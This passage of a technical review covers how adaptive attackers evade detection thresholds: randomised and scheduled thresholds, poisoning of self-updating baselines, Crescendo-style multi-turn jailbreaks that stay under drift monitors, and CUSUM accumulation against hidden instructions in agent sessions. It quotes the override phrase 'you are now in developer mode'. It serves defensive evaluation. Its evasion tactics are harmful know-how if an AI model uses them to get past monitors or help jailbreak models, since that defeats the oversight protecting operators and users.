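| 100% | −10 | 2 | 5.0% |

Using the strict threshold slightly more than 40 per cent of the time discourages strong attacks as effectively as always using it and causes about half as many false alarms, but the weak attack still gets through every time.

How often the defender must use the strict threshold depends mainly on what the attacker loses when caught. Suppose a strong attack gains R if it succeeds and loses C if it fails, while a weak attack gains w. The attacker is indifferent between them when the probability of the strict threshold is p = (R − w)/(R + C). With R = 10 and w = 2, this is 40 per cent if C = 10 and 80 per cent if C = 0. The defender must use the strict threshold more often if the attacker can retry. An attacker who wants something only once, such as a single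 stolen file, can repeat the strong attack until it works. They fail p/(1 − p) times on average before succeeding, so the attack is worth 10 − Cp/(1 − p). The defender then has to use the strict threshold 44 per cent of the time if C = 10, and 89 per cent if C = 1. If the attacker loses nothing by failing, the defender has to use it always, because otherwise the attacker can keep trying until the lax threshold is in use. A user who loses only a free chatbot account is close to this last case.

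The game also requires that a lower score means a weaker attack. This is true of password guessing, where staying under a strict limit means making fewer guesses. It is much less true of prompt injections, which can score low and still do all the harm the attacker wants. In the example, the attack that stays under the strict threshold would then also be worth 10, and no choice of p would help. The analysis also assumes that all adaptive attackers have the same known gains and losses and can aim just below any threshold.

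Lisý and colleagues calculated the best probabilities for randomising the threshold of a real network intrusion detector, using ROC curves for many kinds of suspicious activity. They set the attacker's maximum gain at 10 and the loss from a blocked network address at 2. Compared with the best fixed threshold, randomising reduced the defender's expected loss by 5 to 20 per cent across 34 curves, with an average of 15 per cent. When the defender did not announce the probabilities in advance, the average reduction was 9 per cent. Announcing them helped because an attacker who knew them could settle on a weaker attack, whereas one who didn't varied the strength of the attack too.

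The savings may be hard to obtain in practice. In one example, the defender used a lenient threshold 54 per cent of the time, and adapting attackers cut the strength of their attacks by more than half. But 13.5 per cent of the time, the defender used a threshold that flagged nearly 80 per cent of harmless events. Few operators would tolerate that, even if it minimised the expected cost in the model.

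Randomising between two thresholds also differs from using one in the middle. Engineers often join two points on a ROC curve with a straight line, because randomly mixing the two thresholds achieves any pair of rates on the line. Lisý and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails when the attacker adapts. An attacker facing a single middle threshold aims just below it, while one facing the mixture aims below one of the two original thresholds, and the defender's losses can be quite different.

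Vorobeychik and Li studied a defender who switches at random between two whole detectors. If the detectors disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the defender uses the first with probability p, the attacker's best copy of the defence will still differ from it on a share Δ × min(p, 1 − p) of inputs. With 10 per cent disagreement and equal use, that is 5 per cent. The defender gains most when the detectors often disagree, but two accurate detectors are both nearly always right, so they cannot disagree often. Vorobeychik and Li found that the best policy was usually either to use both detectors equally or not to randomise at all. Equal use worked best against targeted attacks, while using only the more accurate detector usually worked best against indiscriminate ones.

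The tester should judge a randomised threshold by the defender's expected loss over the random draws, against an attacker who knows the probabilities and makes the best use of them, including by retrying. If the tester also reveals each draw in advance, the attacker can wait for the lax threshold, which makes the test unfair to the defence. Running a fixed set of attacks against random draws makes the defence look better than it is, because nobody chose those attacks to exploit the probabilities. The tester should also report how the result changes with the attacker's loss from getting caught, which is the hardest number in the calculation to know.

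### Moving the threshold on a schedule

A moving threshold can help even if the attacker knows exactly how it will move. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, considered an attacker who tampers with sensors in a city's water network. Tampering does more damage when people use more water. A lower threshold detects tampering sooner but causes more false alarms for staff to investigate.

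In a simulation of one day by Ghafouri and colleagues, the best fixed threshold gave a total loss of 181.86 (in arbitrary units) from damage and false alarms combined. The attacker's best option was to start in hour 9, which caused damage of 99. They then let the threshold vary by the hour, with a penalty of 10 for each change. The best schedule was very lenient until hour 11, strict from hour 12 to hour 15 and fairly strict afterwards. The attacker, who knew the schedule, could now cause damage of at most 39, and the total loss fell by 24 per cent to 138.88. The defender gained by accepting more false alarms in the hours when an attack would do the most damage. When the penalty for each change was 45 or more, the best schedule kept the threshold fixed.

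### Re-estimating the threshold from recent data

Many monitors recalculate their baseline from recent data, because normal behaviour changes and a fixed threshold would eventually flag too much or too little. An attacker who contributes to that data can send traffic that shifts the baseline until an attack looks normal. This is called poisoning, or a boiling-frog attack when it is done gradually.

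Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, used data from Abilene, an American research network, to test whether an attacker could distort what a detector learned as normal traffic. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic, and flagged traffic that fitted those patterns badly. It normally missed 4 per cent of simulated denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The attacker first added junk traffic along the route of the later attack, so that the detector learned to treat large swings there as normal. A week of junk that raised traffic on the route by 10 per cent increased the miss rate to 24 per cent. Raising the volume by 5 per cent a week for three weeks increased it to 50 per cent.

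Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far poisoning can shift the centre of a simpler detector. The detector averages the last n accepted data points to get this centre, and flags any new point more than a distance r from it. The attacker's best strategy is to send points just inside the limit, in the direction of the eventual attack. Each one moves the centre by r/n, so i points move it by i/n radii. With a window of 1,000 points, moving the centre by three radii takes 3,000 points.

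A detector that never discards old data is much harder to move, because each new point counts for less than the one before. If the detector starts with n points, an attacker must add at least n(e^D − 1) more to move its centre by D radii. For three radii and 1,000 starting points, that minimum is about 19,000. But such a detector also adjusts ever more slowly to real changes, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

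The best protection is a large amount of traffic that the attacker doesn't control. Suppose the attacker sends a share ν of all points. Each of their points pushes the centre outwards by one unit, while each harmless point pulls it back in proportion to the distance D it has already moved. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the centre never moves further on average than

D = ν/(1 − ν),

however long the attacker continues. An attacker with 5 per cent of the traffic can shift it by about 0.05 radii, and one with 20 per cent by 0.25.

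Kloft and Laskov compared these limits with 20 kinds of attack on web servers, using real web requests as the harmless traffic. To make an attack look normal, the attacker had to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2 per cent, simulated poisoning failed when the attacker supplied 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded at 16 per cent. A busy website is therefore fairly safe from an attacker who can send only a small part of its traffic. A monitor that compares each user with that user's own history lacks this protection, because an attacker supplies all the data for their own account.

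The limit holds only while the detector keeps accepting harmless points. As the centre moves, some of these points fall outside the radius and no longer pull the centre back, so the attacker progresses faster. The rejected points are also false alarms, so the operator can notice the change. Kloft and Laskov suggest monitoring the false-positive rate, and restoring an earlier safe version of the baseline and suspending updates if the rate passes a set level. They found 0.5 per cent a reasonable level for their data.

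Another common safeguard is to stop updating the threshold during an alarm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Time Meets Space*, used it in a detector for flooding attacks, which make network traffic less varied than usual. The detector raises an alarm when a measure of variety falls below a threshold, and recalculates the threshold only from periods without an alarm. In ordinary traffic, the threshold can become at most 10 per cent more lenient at each update, and in heavy traffic it cannot become more lenient at all.

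Freezing updates during an alarm stops an obvious attack from corrupting the baseline, but a boiling-frog attacker avoids setting off alarms. A 10 per cent limit on each step still lets the threshold halve in seven steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues exclude slow, stealthy attacks from their threat model, so their good results on floods are not evidence about poisoning. Limiting the total distance from a baseline that someone has checked would stop gradual movement, but someone would have to approve real changes. Freezing also lets attackers set off alarms on purpose to keep the baseline out of date, until ordinary traffic starts causing false alarms and the operator is tempted to switch the detector off.

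How easily an attacker can move a baseline depends heavily on the system. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, followed up the work on Abilene with a defence whose estimate of normal traffic is less sensitive to extreme values. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that attackers could poison detectors for industrial control systems, but that these detectors resisted poisoning better than those in other fields.

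A test of a self-adjusting detector therefore has to run for as long as poisoning might take, with the attacker present from the start. The tester should report how much time and what share of the traffic the attacker needed, and how the false-positive rate changed during that time. If the tester restored a clean baseline before each attack, gradual poisoning would be impossible and the test would miss the weakness.

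## How does slow escalation stay under a drift threshold?

An attacker can also escalate gradually within a single conversation, without shifting the detector's baseline. Each message goes slightly further than the one before, so the harmful request looks like a natural next question. Many defenders respond by measuring drift, the change in a conversation relative to some reference, and raising an alarm when the drift crosses a threshold.

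### Why defenders measure drift

The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker first asks a harmless question related to their goal. Each later message builds on the model's last answer and asks for a little more, while hardly mentioning the goal. Russinovich and his co-authors compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, where agreeing to a small request makes someone more likely to agree to a larger one. Because the escalation relies heavily on the model's own replies, a filter that reads only the user's messages has little to detect.

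A stateless detector judges each message alone, while a stateful one also uses earlier messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes harmful sessions in which every turn scores below the detector's threshold. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because the individual messages resemble what ordinary users ask. People can write such conversations without special tools, and *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) mentions a collection of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by hand. It argues from this and similar evidence that a detector has to consider the whole dialogue.

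### Four measures of drift

Most drift measures start from an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. These numbers define an arrow, and texts about similar things have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their arrows. It is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

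The simplest measure is the change since the last turn, which picks up abrupt changes of subject.

A defender can instead measure how far the conversation has moved from its start. Mishra and colleagues embed the user's stated purpose when a session begins and compare later summaries of the conversation with it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) uses a fixed reference from outside the conversation, a sample reply that fits the chatbot's intended role. It escalates replies that are too far from the sample rather than blocking them, because legitimate replies vary too.

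A detector that measures closeness to known harmful content needs no starting point. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that directs each request to a suitable model and can also look for jailbreaks. For each user message, one of its detectors takes the highest similarity to any stored jailbreak example and subtracts the highest similarity to any stored harmless one. The conversation's score is the highest result for any message so far, and the default threshold is 0.10. Liu and colleagues intended this to catch "boiling frog" attacks, but the score doesn't accumulate across messages, so a conversation in which every message scores 0.09 never triggers the detector. Checking each message separately against the same threshold would catch exactly the same conversations.

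Defenders who run the model themselves can also track its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, because an attack may change these even when its wording looks innocent. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, recorded the activations at each user turn and measured how far they had moved since the last turn and in total.

### Nine steps of ten degrees

Suppose an attacker turns the conversation by 10 degrees at each step, always in the same direction:

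| Step | Distance from previous message | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.357 |
| 7 | 0.015 | 0.658 |
| 9 | 0.015 | 1.000 |

A limit of 0.05 on the change per step never fires, although the conversation ends at right angles to where it began. A limit of 0.3 on the distance from the start fires at the fifth step.

Tightening the limit on each step helps little. A limit of 0.05 allows steps of about 18 degrees, so an attacker can cover the 90 degrees in five steps. A limit of 0.01 allows steps of about 8 degrees, so the attacker needs twelve. For small angles the cosine distance is roughly θ²/2, with θ in radians, so making the limit five times stricter multiplies the number of steps by only about √5, or 2.2. The stricter limit also flags many more harmless changes of subject.

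Adding up the cosine distances doesn't solve the problem either, because the sum shrinks as the attacker takes smaller steps. The nine steps add up to only 0.137, and covering the same angle in 90 steps of 1 degree would bring the total down to 0.014.

Straight-line distances between the tips of the arrows work better. If every arrow has length 1, each 10-degree step covers 0.174 and the nine steps cover 1.57. The total can never be less than the straight-line distance from start to finish, which is 1.41. But harmless conversations cover distance too. A chat of 20 messages that swings back and forth by 30 degrees with each new message covers 9.8, over six times as much as the attack, and ends close to where it started.

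Some monitors compare the conversation with its recent past. *HoloAegis* (2026) keeps two running averages of the embeddings, a fast one that follows the latest messages and a slow one that gives older messages more weight, and raises an alarm when they are too far apart. Suppose the newest message has a weight of 0.5 in the fast average and 0.1 in the slow one. If the conversation turns by 10 degrees a message, the averages are about 0.3 apart by the ninth step. At 2 degrees a message, the gap settles at about 0.04, even though the conversation turns through 90 degrees in 45 messages. The slow average serves as the reference, and it shifts with the attacker's messages, as does a baseline that a detector re-estimates from recent traffic. Cumulative statistics such as CUSUM are meant to avoid this by adding up small excesses.

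Measuring drift from a fixed starting point catches even the slowest escalation, because the starting point does not move with the conversation. It also flags harmless changes of topic, such as when a user asks about a recipe and then about a tax return.

### When the harmful goal is close to the start

The example put the attacker's goal 90 degrees from the opening message. A real attacker chooses the opening and can start much closer to the goal. "How do banks spot forged cheques?" and "How could a forged cheque get past a bank?" use nearly the same words, but only the second asks for help with fraud. If their embeddings are 20 degrees apart, the distance between them is 0.06. This is below the 0.3 limit on distance from the start, and a limit low enough to catch it would flag most ordinary conversations.

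Embeddings mainly reflect what a text is about, but harm often depends on something else. *HoloAegis* also has a detector that compares text with stored reference points. Its AUROC was 0.987 on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, but only 0.625 on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Adding reference points did not help, since the AUROC on XSTest fell from 0.731 with 30 points to 0.625 with 300. A drift measure built on the same embeddings is likely to make the same mistakes, although these figures are not for drift.

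Some attacks barely change the subject. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a detector trained on eight kinds of multi-turn jailbreak. In one of them, a harmless discussion ends with a request to rewrite the earlier text in a harmful form. The final message doesn't have to mention anything dangerous, because it refers back to that text.

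In other attacks, no message comes close to the harmful goal. Mishra and colleagues describe users who ask a series of acceptable technical questions whose answers together make up a prohibited procedure. The user can combine the answers after the conversation ends.

Mishra and colleagues combined the distance from the start with two other signals, one for accumulated sensitive information and one for the model's growing willingness to comply. A weighted sum of the three had an AUROC of about 0.60 on their benchmark, not much better than guessing. A small neural network trained on synthetic conversations reached 0.919 on human-written attacks, so conversations contain useful signs of escalation that a simple sum doesn't capture. That score may be too high, because the attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections and the network may partly have learned to tell the collections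 apart.

### Four defences and the attackers they faced

Designers have built more elaborate drift defences but have rarely tested them against attackers who try to keep drift low. *Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Semantic Drift Monitor. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) and *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) each propose a defence of the same name. The table compares these three defences with Kulkarni's activation detector.

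| Defence | What it follows | Main result | Did the tested attacker know the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Drift Monitor | Closeness to the average harmful prompt | 76% detection at 5% false positives | Not in this test, but in a second one |
| DeepContext | A learned summary of the conversation | 83% detection at about 3.5% false positives | No |
| THRD | A language model's judgements of the message, history and reply | Attack success of 0.2 to 4.0% | No, but the attacks reacted to replies |
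| Kulkarni's detector | Activations and their movement | 89.4% detection at 2.4% false positives | No, evasion was only simulated |

The Semantic Drift Monitor embeds each message together with the model's reply and measures how similar the embedding is to a "harmful centroid", the average embedding of prompts from two public collections of harmful requests. It flags a session if the highest similarity so far, the average similarity or the latest rise in similarity exceeds its threshold. Kulshreshtha and colleagues set the three thresholds using ordinary multi-turn conversations.

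Kulshreshtha and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew the rule and kept the average down by letting the score fall back between steps. The attack success rate rose from 26 to 43 per cent, but the attack needed about twice as many queries. They write that the method also kept the rises small, but the largest rise in their illustrative scores (0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 0.15, 0.8) is 0.65. A steady climb from 0.2 to 0.8 in the same number of turns would need rises of only 0.12. The attack was therefore probably not the best one available against this monitor, and 43 per cent is best read as a lower bound on the success rate of an attacker who knows the rule.

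DeepContext feeds an embedding of each message into a recurrent neural network, which updates a summary of the conversation after every turn. A classifier then takes the summary and the latest message as input. Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext on 210 fixed multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. They reported that 86 per cent of the conversations it flagged were attacks, which implies about 28 false alarms.

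They also found that giving a detector more history does not necessarily help. Three of the four language models used as detectors did worse reading the whole conversation than reading only the last five turns, and the fourth did no better. Harmless early turns seem to dilute the evidence. But a detector that reads only five turns can miss an attack spread over more than five.

THRD uses a language model's judgement instead of distances. At each turn, the model rates the current message from 1 to 5. THRD raises this rating if the model judges that the history shows harmful intent or that the last reply might help with harm. The history counts most when the current message looks harmless, and not at all when the message has the top rating. A steadily rising score adds a further penalty. Once THRD has refused a request, it refuses everything else in that conversation.

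Ma and colleagues tested THRD with two automated attack systems that succeeded 73 to 100 per cent of the time on undefended models. Both systems adjusted their messages to the model's replies, but nobody had optimised them against THRD's scoring. They also escalated quickly, so THRD caught nearly all of one system's attacks within three turns. Their low success rates against THRD are therefore weak evidence of how well it handles slow escalation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed around the scoring, or spread over much longer conversations, might do better.

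Kulkarni's detector combines the activations with five measures of how they move. The activations are essential, because a simple threshold on total movement caught 99 to 100 per cent of attacks but also flagged 29 to 62 per cent of harmless conversations. This is consistent with harmless chats also moving a lot as they wander. The full detector was much weaker on conversations between real users and chatbots. It caught 52 to 58 per cent of the attacks there, depending on the model, and only 31 to 42 per cent in conversations of more than 20 turns, which give an attacker the most turns to escalate slowly.

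Differences in conversation length can make any of these tests look better than it should. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks and predicted from the path of each conversation whether the attack had succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.991. But successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight, so path length revealed whether the attack had succeeded. When they compared only the first six turns of longer conversations, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

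The same problem arises when attacks are compared with harmless conversations, which Ozmen and Majumdar did not do. In the DeepContext test, attacks had a median of seven turns and harmless conversations a median of four. Mishra and colleagues found a worse case in an existing data set for telling gradual attacks from direct ones. Every gradual attack had three user turns and every direct attack had one, so counting turns gave an AUROC of 1.

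### Does evading the monitor defeat the attack?

Kulshreshtha and colleagues argue that their monitor is fundamentally difficult to evade because approaching a harmful goal and keeping the score low are "contradictory goals". Kulkarni similarly argues that an attacker who keeps activations from moving enough to be detected would no longer be steering the model. If they are right, low-drift escalation is not a serious threat, because an attack that evaded the monitor would not meet the harm condition.

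The argument is that a successful attack must reach its harmful goal, that reaching the goal pushes the score over the threshold, and that crossing the threshold sets off the alarm. This works only if the score rises whenever the harm does, and by enough to cross the threshold before the harm is done.

The Semantic Drift Monitor's own results contradict the premise that every successful attack must cross a threshold and so be detected. The monitor missed 24 per cent of the unadapted attacks, and 26 per cent succeeded despite it.

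Slow escalation probably stays under the threshold partly because the monitor measures similarity to an average of many harmful requests rather than to the attacker's particular goal. A conversation can approach one harmful request without getting very close to the average. Suppose there are 25 harmful topics, all at right angles to one another. Each topic's cosine similarity to the average is then 1/√25, or 0.2, so an attacker who reached one topic exactly would score only 0.2. Real harmful topics overlap, so real scores would be higher, but the attacker's goal would still differ from the average. Comparing each message with the nearest known example instead of the average would help only with goals that resemble an example.

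Kulkarni's evidence for the claim comes from a simulation that moved the recorded activations for the openly harmful turns part of the way back towards those of the turn before. Detection fell below half only when this removed 80 to 90 per cent of the movement. But nobody wrote messages that would produce the altered activations, or checked whether a conversation with so little movement could still do harm. The simulation therefore doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker to remove that much movement. Kulkarni acknowledges that the test did not include an attacker who writes messages with the detector in mind.

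Another of Kulkarni's experiments supports the claim better. In 329 synthetic conversations with a longer build-up, the detector caught 66 to 83 per cent of attacks before the first openly harmful turn, compared with 22 to 26 per cent in the original set, because slower escalation gave it more chances to catch an attack. However, these conversations were not designed to evade the detector, so they show only that slow escalation is risky for an attacker who takes no precautions.

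The most direct evidence against the premise comes from Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect harmful answers from a model's activations. The probes were at least 99.7 per cent accurate on answers to single requests. The researchers then took the final, harmful answers from five successful Crescendo conversations and varied how many of the preceding turns they included in the model's input.

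The answer's wording stayed the same, and so did the harm it could do. But as the model read more of the conversation, the probes generally classified less of the answer as harmful. With the full conversation included, the model's activations for the answer were closer to those for harmless text, so the gradual approach had lowered the score.

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only five conversations in depth, on two versions of one small model, and trained their probes on single requests. Kulkarni's results suggest that a probe trained on whole conversations might do better. Still, a score that tracks harm almost perfectly in single exchanges can stop tracking it when an attacker builds up to the same answer gradually. One of the two model versions had extra training to interrupt harmful answers. In the original tests of that training, unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8 per cent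 of the time on average, compared with 54.2 per cent for automated Crescendo attacks.

The weaker claim that evasion usually makes attacks harder or less effective is more plausible. The attacker who knew the Semantic Drift Monitor's rule needed twice as many queries and still failed more than half the time. Biswas's rewritten prompt injections also became less effective as they became harder to detect. To measure this effect, a tester can have the attacker minimise the score while still meeting the harm condition, then record how often the attack succeeds below each possible threshold. In some physical systems, engineers can calculate the most damage an attacker could do below a threshold, because known equations connect sensor readings to damage. No such equations connect a conversation's embedding to the harm it does, so testers have to measure the effect of evasion on chatbot attacks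 by experiment.

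## Can evidence added up over time catch slow escalation?

Slow escalation works because a threshold ignores every message that scores below it. A long run of mildly suspicious messages may still be good evidence of an attack, so a defender can try adding the scores up. Statisticians have done this since the 1950s to detect when an industrial process goes off course. But unlike an industrial process, an attacker chooses messages to avoid setting off an alarm.

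### Averaging and adding

Averaging the scores in a conversation, the obvious way to use its history, misses a long run of mildly suspicious messages, because an average can never exceed the highest score in it. This is true even if recent messages get more weight. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) points out that twenty messages that each score 0.5 have the same average as one such message, so they never reach a threshold of 0.7.

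Corll proposed a formula for firewalls that have to judge a conversation without calling a language model. It takes the highest message score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that match a suspicious pattern, plus bonuses, for example when scores rise steadily. The formula caught 90.8 per cent of 588 attacks, nearly all assembled from known attack phrases, and flagged 1.2 per cent of about 10,000 harmless conversations.

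An attacker can lower a conversation's score by adding harmless messages. If every message matches a pattern worth 0.3, the conversation scores 0.75 and the firewall blocks it, but if one message in four is harmless, the score falls to 0.64 and the conversation gets through. Of the 54 attacks that the formula missed, 39 used only such low-scoring patterns, in too small a share of their messages. The formula also caught none of the Crescendo-style attacks in a separate collection. Its patterns are stock phrases such as "you are now in developer mode", which an attacker who escalates slowly doesn't need.

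### How CUSUM works

The best-known method of adding up scores is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The defender chooses an allowance k, usually close to the typical score of a harmless event, and an alarm level h. A running total g starts at 0, and after each event with score s the defender sets

g = max(0, g + s − k).

The alarm goes off when g reaches h.

Suppose k is 0.43, h is 0.5, and a separate threshold flags any single event that scores 0.50 or more. If every event scores 0.48, the single-event threshold never fires, but each event adds 0.05 to g and the alarm fires at the tenth event. If every event scores 0.43 or less, g stays at 0 and the alarm never fires.

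Resetting the total to zero whenever it goes negative stops an attacker from using harmless events to offset later suspicious ones. Without the reset, 100 harmless events at 0.40 would bring the total down to −3, and the attacker could then send 69 events at 0.48 before the alarm, instead of nine.

The choice of k matters a great deal. Suppose harmless scores vary independently around 0.43, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. With h still at 0.5, a standard approximation gives:

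| Allowance k | Alarm when every event scores 0.48 | Average number of harmless events before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 10th event | 125 |
| 0.44 | 13th event | 1,000 |
| 0.45 | 17th event | 24,000 |
| 0.46 | 25th event | 900,000 |

When k equals the typical harmless score, half of all harmless events increase g, and a long enough session will set off the alarm by chance. Raising k slightly almost eliminates these false alarms, but it also raises the score that an attacker can maintain indefinitely without setting off the alarm. In real conversations, neighbouring messages tend to have similar scores, which makes false alarms more frequent than those in the table.

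An attacker who knows k can also alternate between events that score 0.48 and events that score 0.38, so that g never rises above 0.05. CUSUM therefore allows any number of mildly suspicious events, as long as enough harmless ones come between them. In some physical systems, this limit on the total excess also limits the damage an attacker can do. It is a much weaker constraint in a chat, where harmless messages take almost no effort to send.

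Adding up scores over time doesn't help if the score can't distinguish attacks from ordinary chats. If an attacker turns a conversation by 10 degrees at each step, it changes less from one message to the next than most ordinary chats do. To avoid flagging those chats, k would have to be higher than the attack's scores, so g would stay at zero.

### CUSUM against fixed attacks

CUSUM has done well in tests on language models, though the attackers in these tests were not trying to beat it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, used it to look for adversarial suffixes within single prompts. These are strings of text that an automated search adds to a harmful request to make the model comply. Their score was the model's uncertainty about the next word or word fragment at each point in the prompt, rescaled so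 that a typical point in the operator's own instructions scored 0. They set k to 0.

The test used 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen so that the average improbability of their wording did not distinguish the two groups. On Llama-2-7B, CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for flagging prompts by their single most uncertain point, without adding up evidence. However, at the threshold that best balanced missed attacks against false alarms, about 20 per cent of the prompts CUSUM flagged were harmless. Since the test had equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, CUSUM must have flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless ones.

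Some of the suffixes had been optimised to evade LLaMA Guard, a different detector, but none had been optimised to evade CUSUM. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers might find suffixes that keep the model's uncertainty low.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to whole conversations. At each turn, its detector uses the model's activations to estimate the risk that a jailbreak is about to succeed. CUSUM subtracts the average for harmless conversations from each estimate and adds up the results. When the total is high but still below the alarm level, the detector simulates how the conversation might continue and can raise the alarm early.

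On the main collection of attacks, the full detector caught 88.7 per cent and flagged 7.9 per cent of harmless conversations. Without the CUSUM step, it caught more attacks, 93.8 per cent, and caught them earlier, but it flagged 13.8 per cent of harmless conversations. CUSUM therefore made the detector less likely to raise an alarm, but it is hard to tell from these figures whether it also made the detector better, because lowering the full detector's alarm level might have caught the missed attacks with the same increase in false alarms. The conversations averaged only about five turns, so small amounts of evidence had little time to build up.

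Yan and colleagues justify their choice of CUSUM with a 1986 proof that it detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. But Alshaalan and Rodrigues note that the classical proofs require independent observations and scores that measure exactly how much more likely each observation is under one hypothesis than the other, and that their own scores meet neither condition. Even where the conditions hold, the proof covers only a change from one fixed pattern of scores to another, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses the second pattern after learning k and h.

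### Amplifying a margin

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, asked whether CUSUM can catch an attack in which every event scores below the threshold. The attacks targeted software agents that use tools such as code repositories. Each attack spread several hidden instructions, such as one to copy a repository to the attacker's server, through the text of a recorded session so that no single event looked alarming.

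Corll used one detector to generate the attacks and another to evaluate them. The program that wrote the instructions revised each one up to six times to keep its score low on the first detector, a language model acting as a judge. The program never saw the second detector, which Corll used to score the finished sessions. This detector combined a simple text classifier with a measure of similarity to known attacks, and its threshold for single events was 0.50. A third model checked that every inserted text contained a usable instruction tied to an action in the session. This check rules out empty insertions but doesn't show that an agent would have obeyed the instruction, so it is weaker than the harm condition.

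For comparison, Corll inserted the same number of harmless texts into other sessions. Corll mainly measured how much the insertions raised the highest value of g in each session. Subtracting the original value mattered because the sessions chosen for attack already tended to score higher than the others.

| Type of action | Median score of inserted attack text | Share scoring 0.46 to 0.50 | Median rise in g, attacks | Median rise in g, harmless insertions | AUROC |
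|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying repositories | 0.434 | 25% | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.708 |
| Files, downloads and shopping | 0.410 | 0% | 0 | 0.024 | 0.167 |

The positive result, an AUROC of 0.708, comes from four attacked sessions and six controls. It means that g rose more in the attacked session than in the control in 17 of the 24 possible pairs. In two of the controls, g rose more than in two of the attacks. If attacks and controls did not differ, a result at least this good would occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time. That figure is, if anything, too low, because the calculation treats the four attacks as independent when they came from only three tasks.

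Corll also measured how much the insertions raised each session's single highest score. On this measure the AUROC was 0.417, slightly worse than guessing, so the rise in g did not come from one conspicuous insertion per session. This suggests that CUSUM was picking up accumulated evidence, but there were too few sessions to establish it. Corll presents the result as demonstrating a mechanism, not as a measured effect.

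The benchmark limited the sample size because it had only three tasks suitable for this kind of attack. Running more models on the same three would have produced more sessions but not much more independent evidence. Even perfect separation of the three tasks from the six controls would arise by chance 1.2 per cent of the time.

CUSUM failed on the other actions. None of the three attacks raised g, while the harmless insertions usually did. The detector gave almost every action a score of about 0.42, whether or not it was part of an attack. Corll tried values of k from 0.25 to 0.50 and found none that worked. At k = 0.25, the highest value of g separated attacked sessions from the others with an AUROC of 0.889, but this reflected the sessions' length and original scores, not the inserted attacks.

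The two results are consistent with how CUSUM is calculated. An event that scores below k adds nothing to g, and one that scores 0.50 or more triggers the ordinary threshold. Accumulation can therefore help only with scores between k and 0.50, a narrow band that Corll puts at roughly 0.45 to 0.50. In an earlier run, with k at 0.451, insertions scoring 0.41 to 0.46 gave an AUROC of 0.463. In another, insertions scoring 0.47 to 0.49 gave an AUROC of 0.75.

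Corll concludes that accumulation can amplify a margin between attacks and harmless events but cannot create one. The program that wrote the instructions had no access to the detector under test, yet its instructions still fell below k. Keeping the two detectors separate ensured that the attacks were not simply fitted to the evaluation, but some real attackers can query the detector they face and could aim below k on purpose. Corll did not test whether the instructions for copying repositories would still work if attackers did this.

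### Level or trend?

CUSUM responds to how high the scores are. A defender can also check whether the scores are rising, which should help when harmless conversations already score high.

*HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) compared the two approaches in a system that diverts suspicious requests to a decoy model. The system divides each message's score by the detector's threshold, so a message is flagged at 1 or more. Jin had a language model write 14 conversations that escalated to a harmful request and 30 harmless ones, then scored every message.

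Rules based on the level of the scores flagged most of the harmless conversations. Flagging a conversation when any message reached 1 caught all 14 attacks but also flagged 73 per cent of the harmless conversations. A rule that accumulated recent scores flagged 97 per cent of the harmless conversations. Harmless messages averaged between 0.92 and 0.99 at every turn, just below the threshold of 1, while the average for attacks rose from 0.94 at the first turn to 1.51 at the fifth. Jin fitted a straight line to each conversation's scores and flagged the conversation if the line rose by at least 0.05 per turn and the last score was at least 1.1. This caught all 14 attacks and flagged 2 of the 30 harmless conversations.

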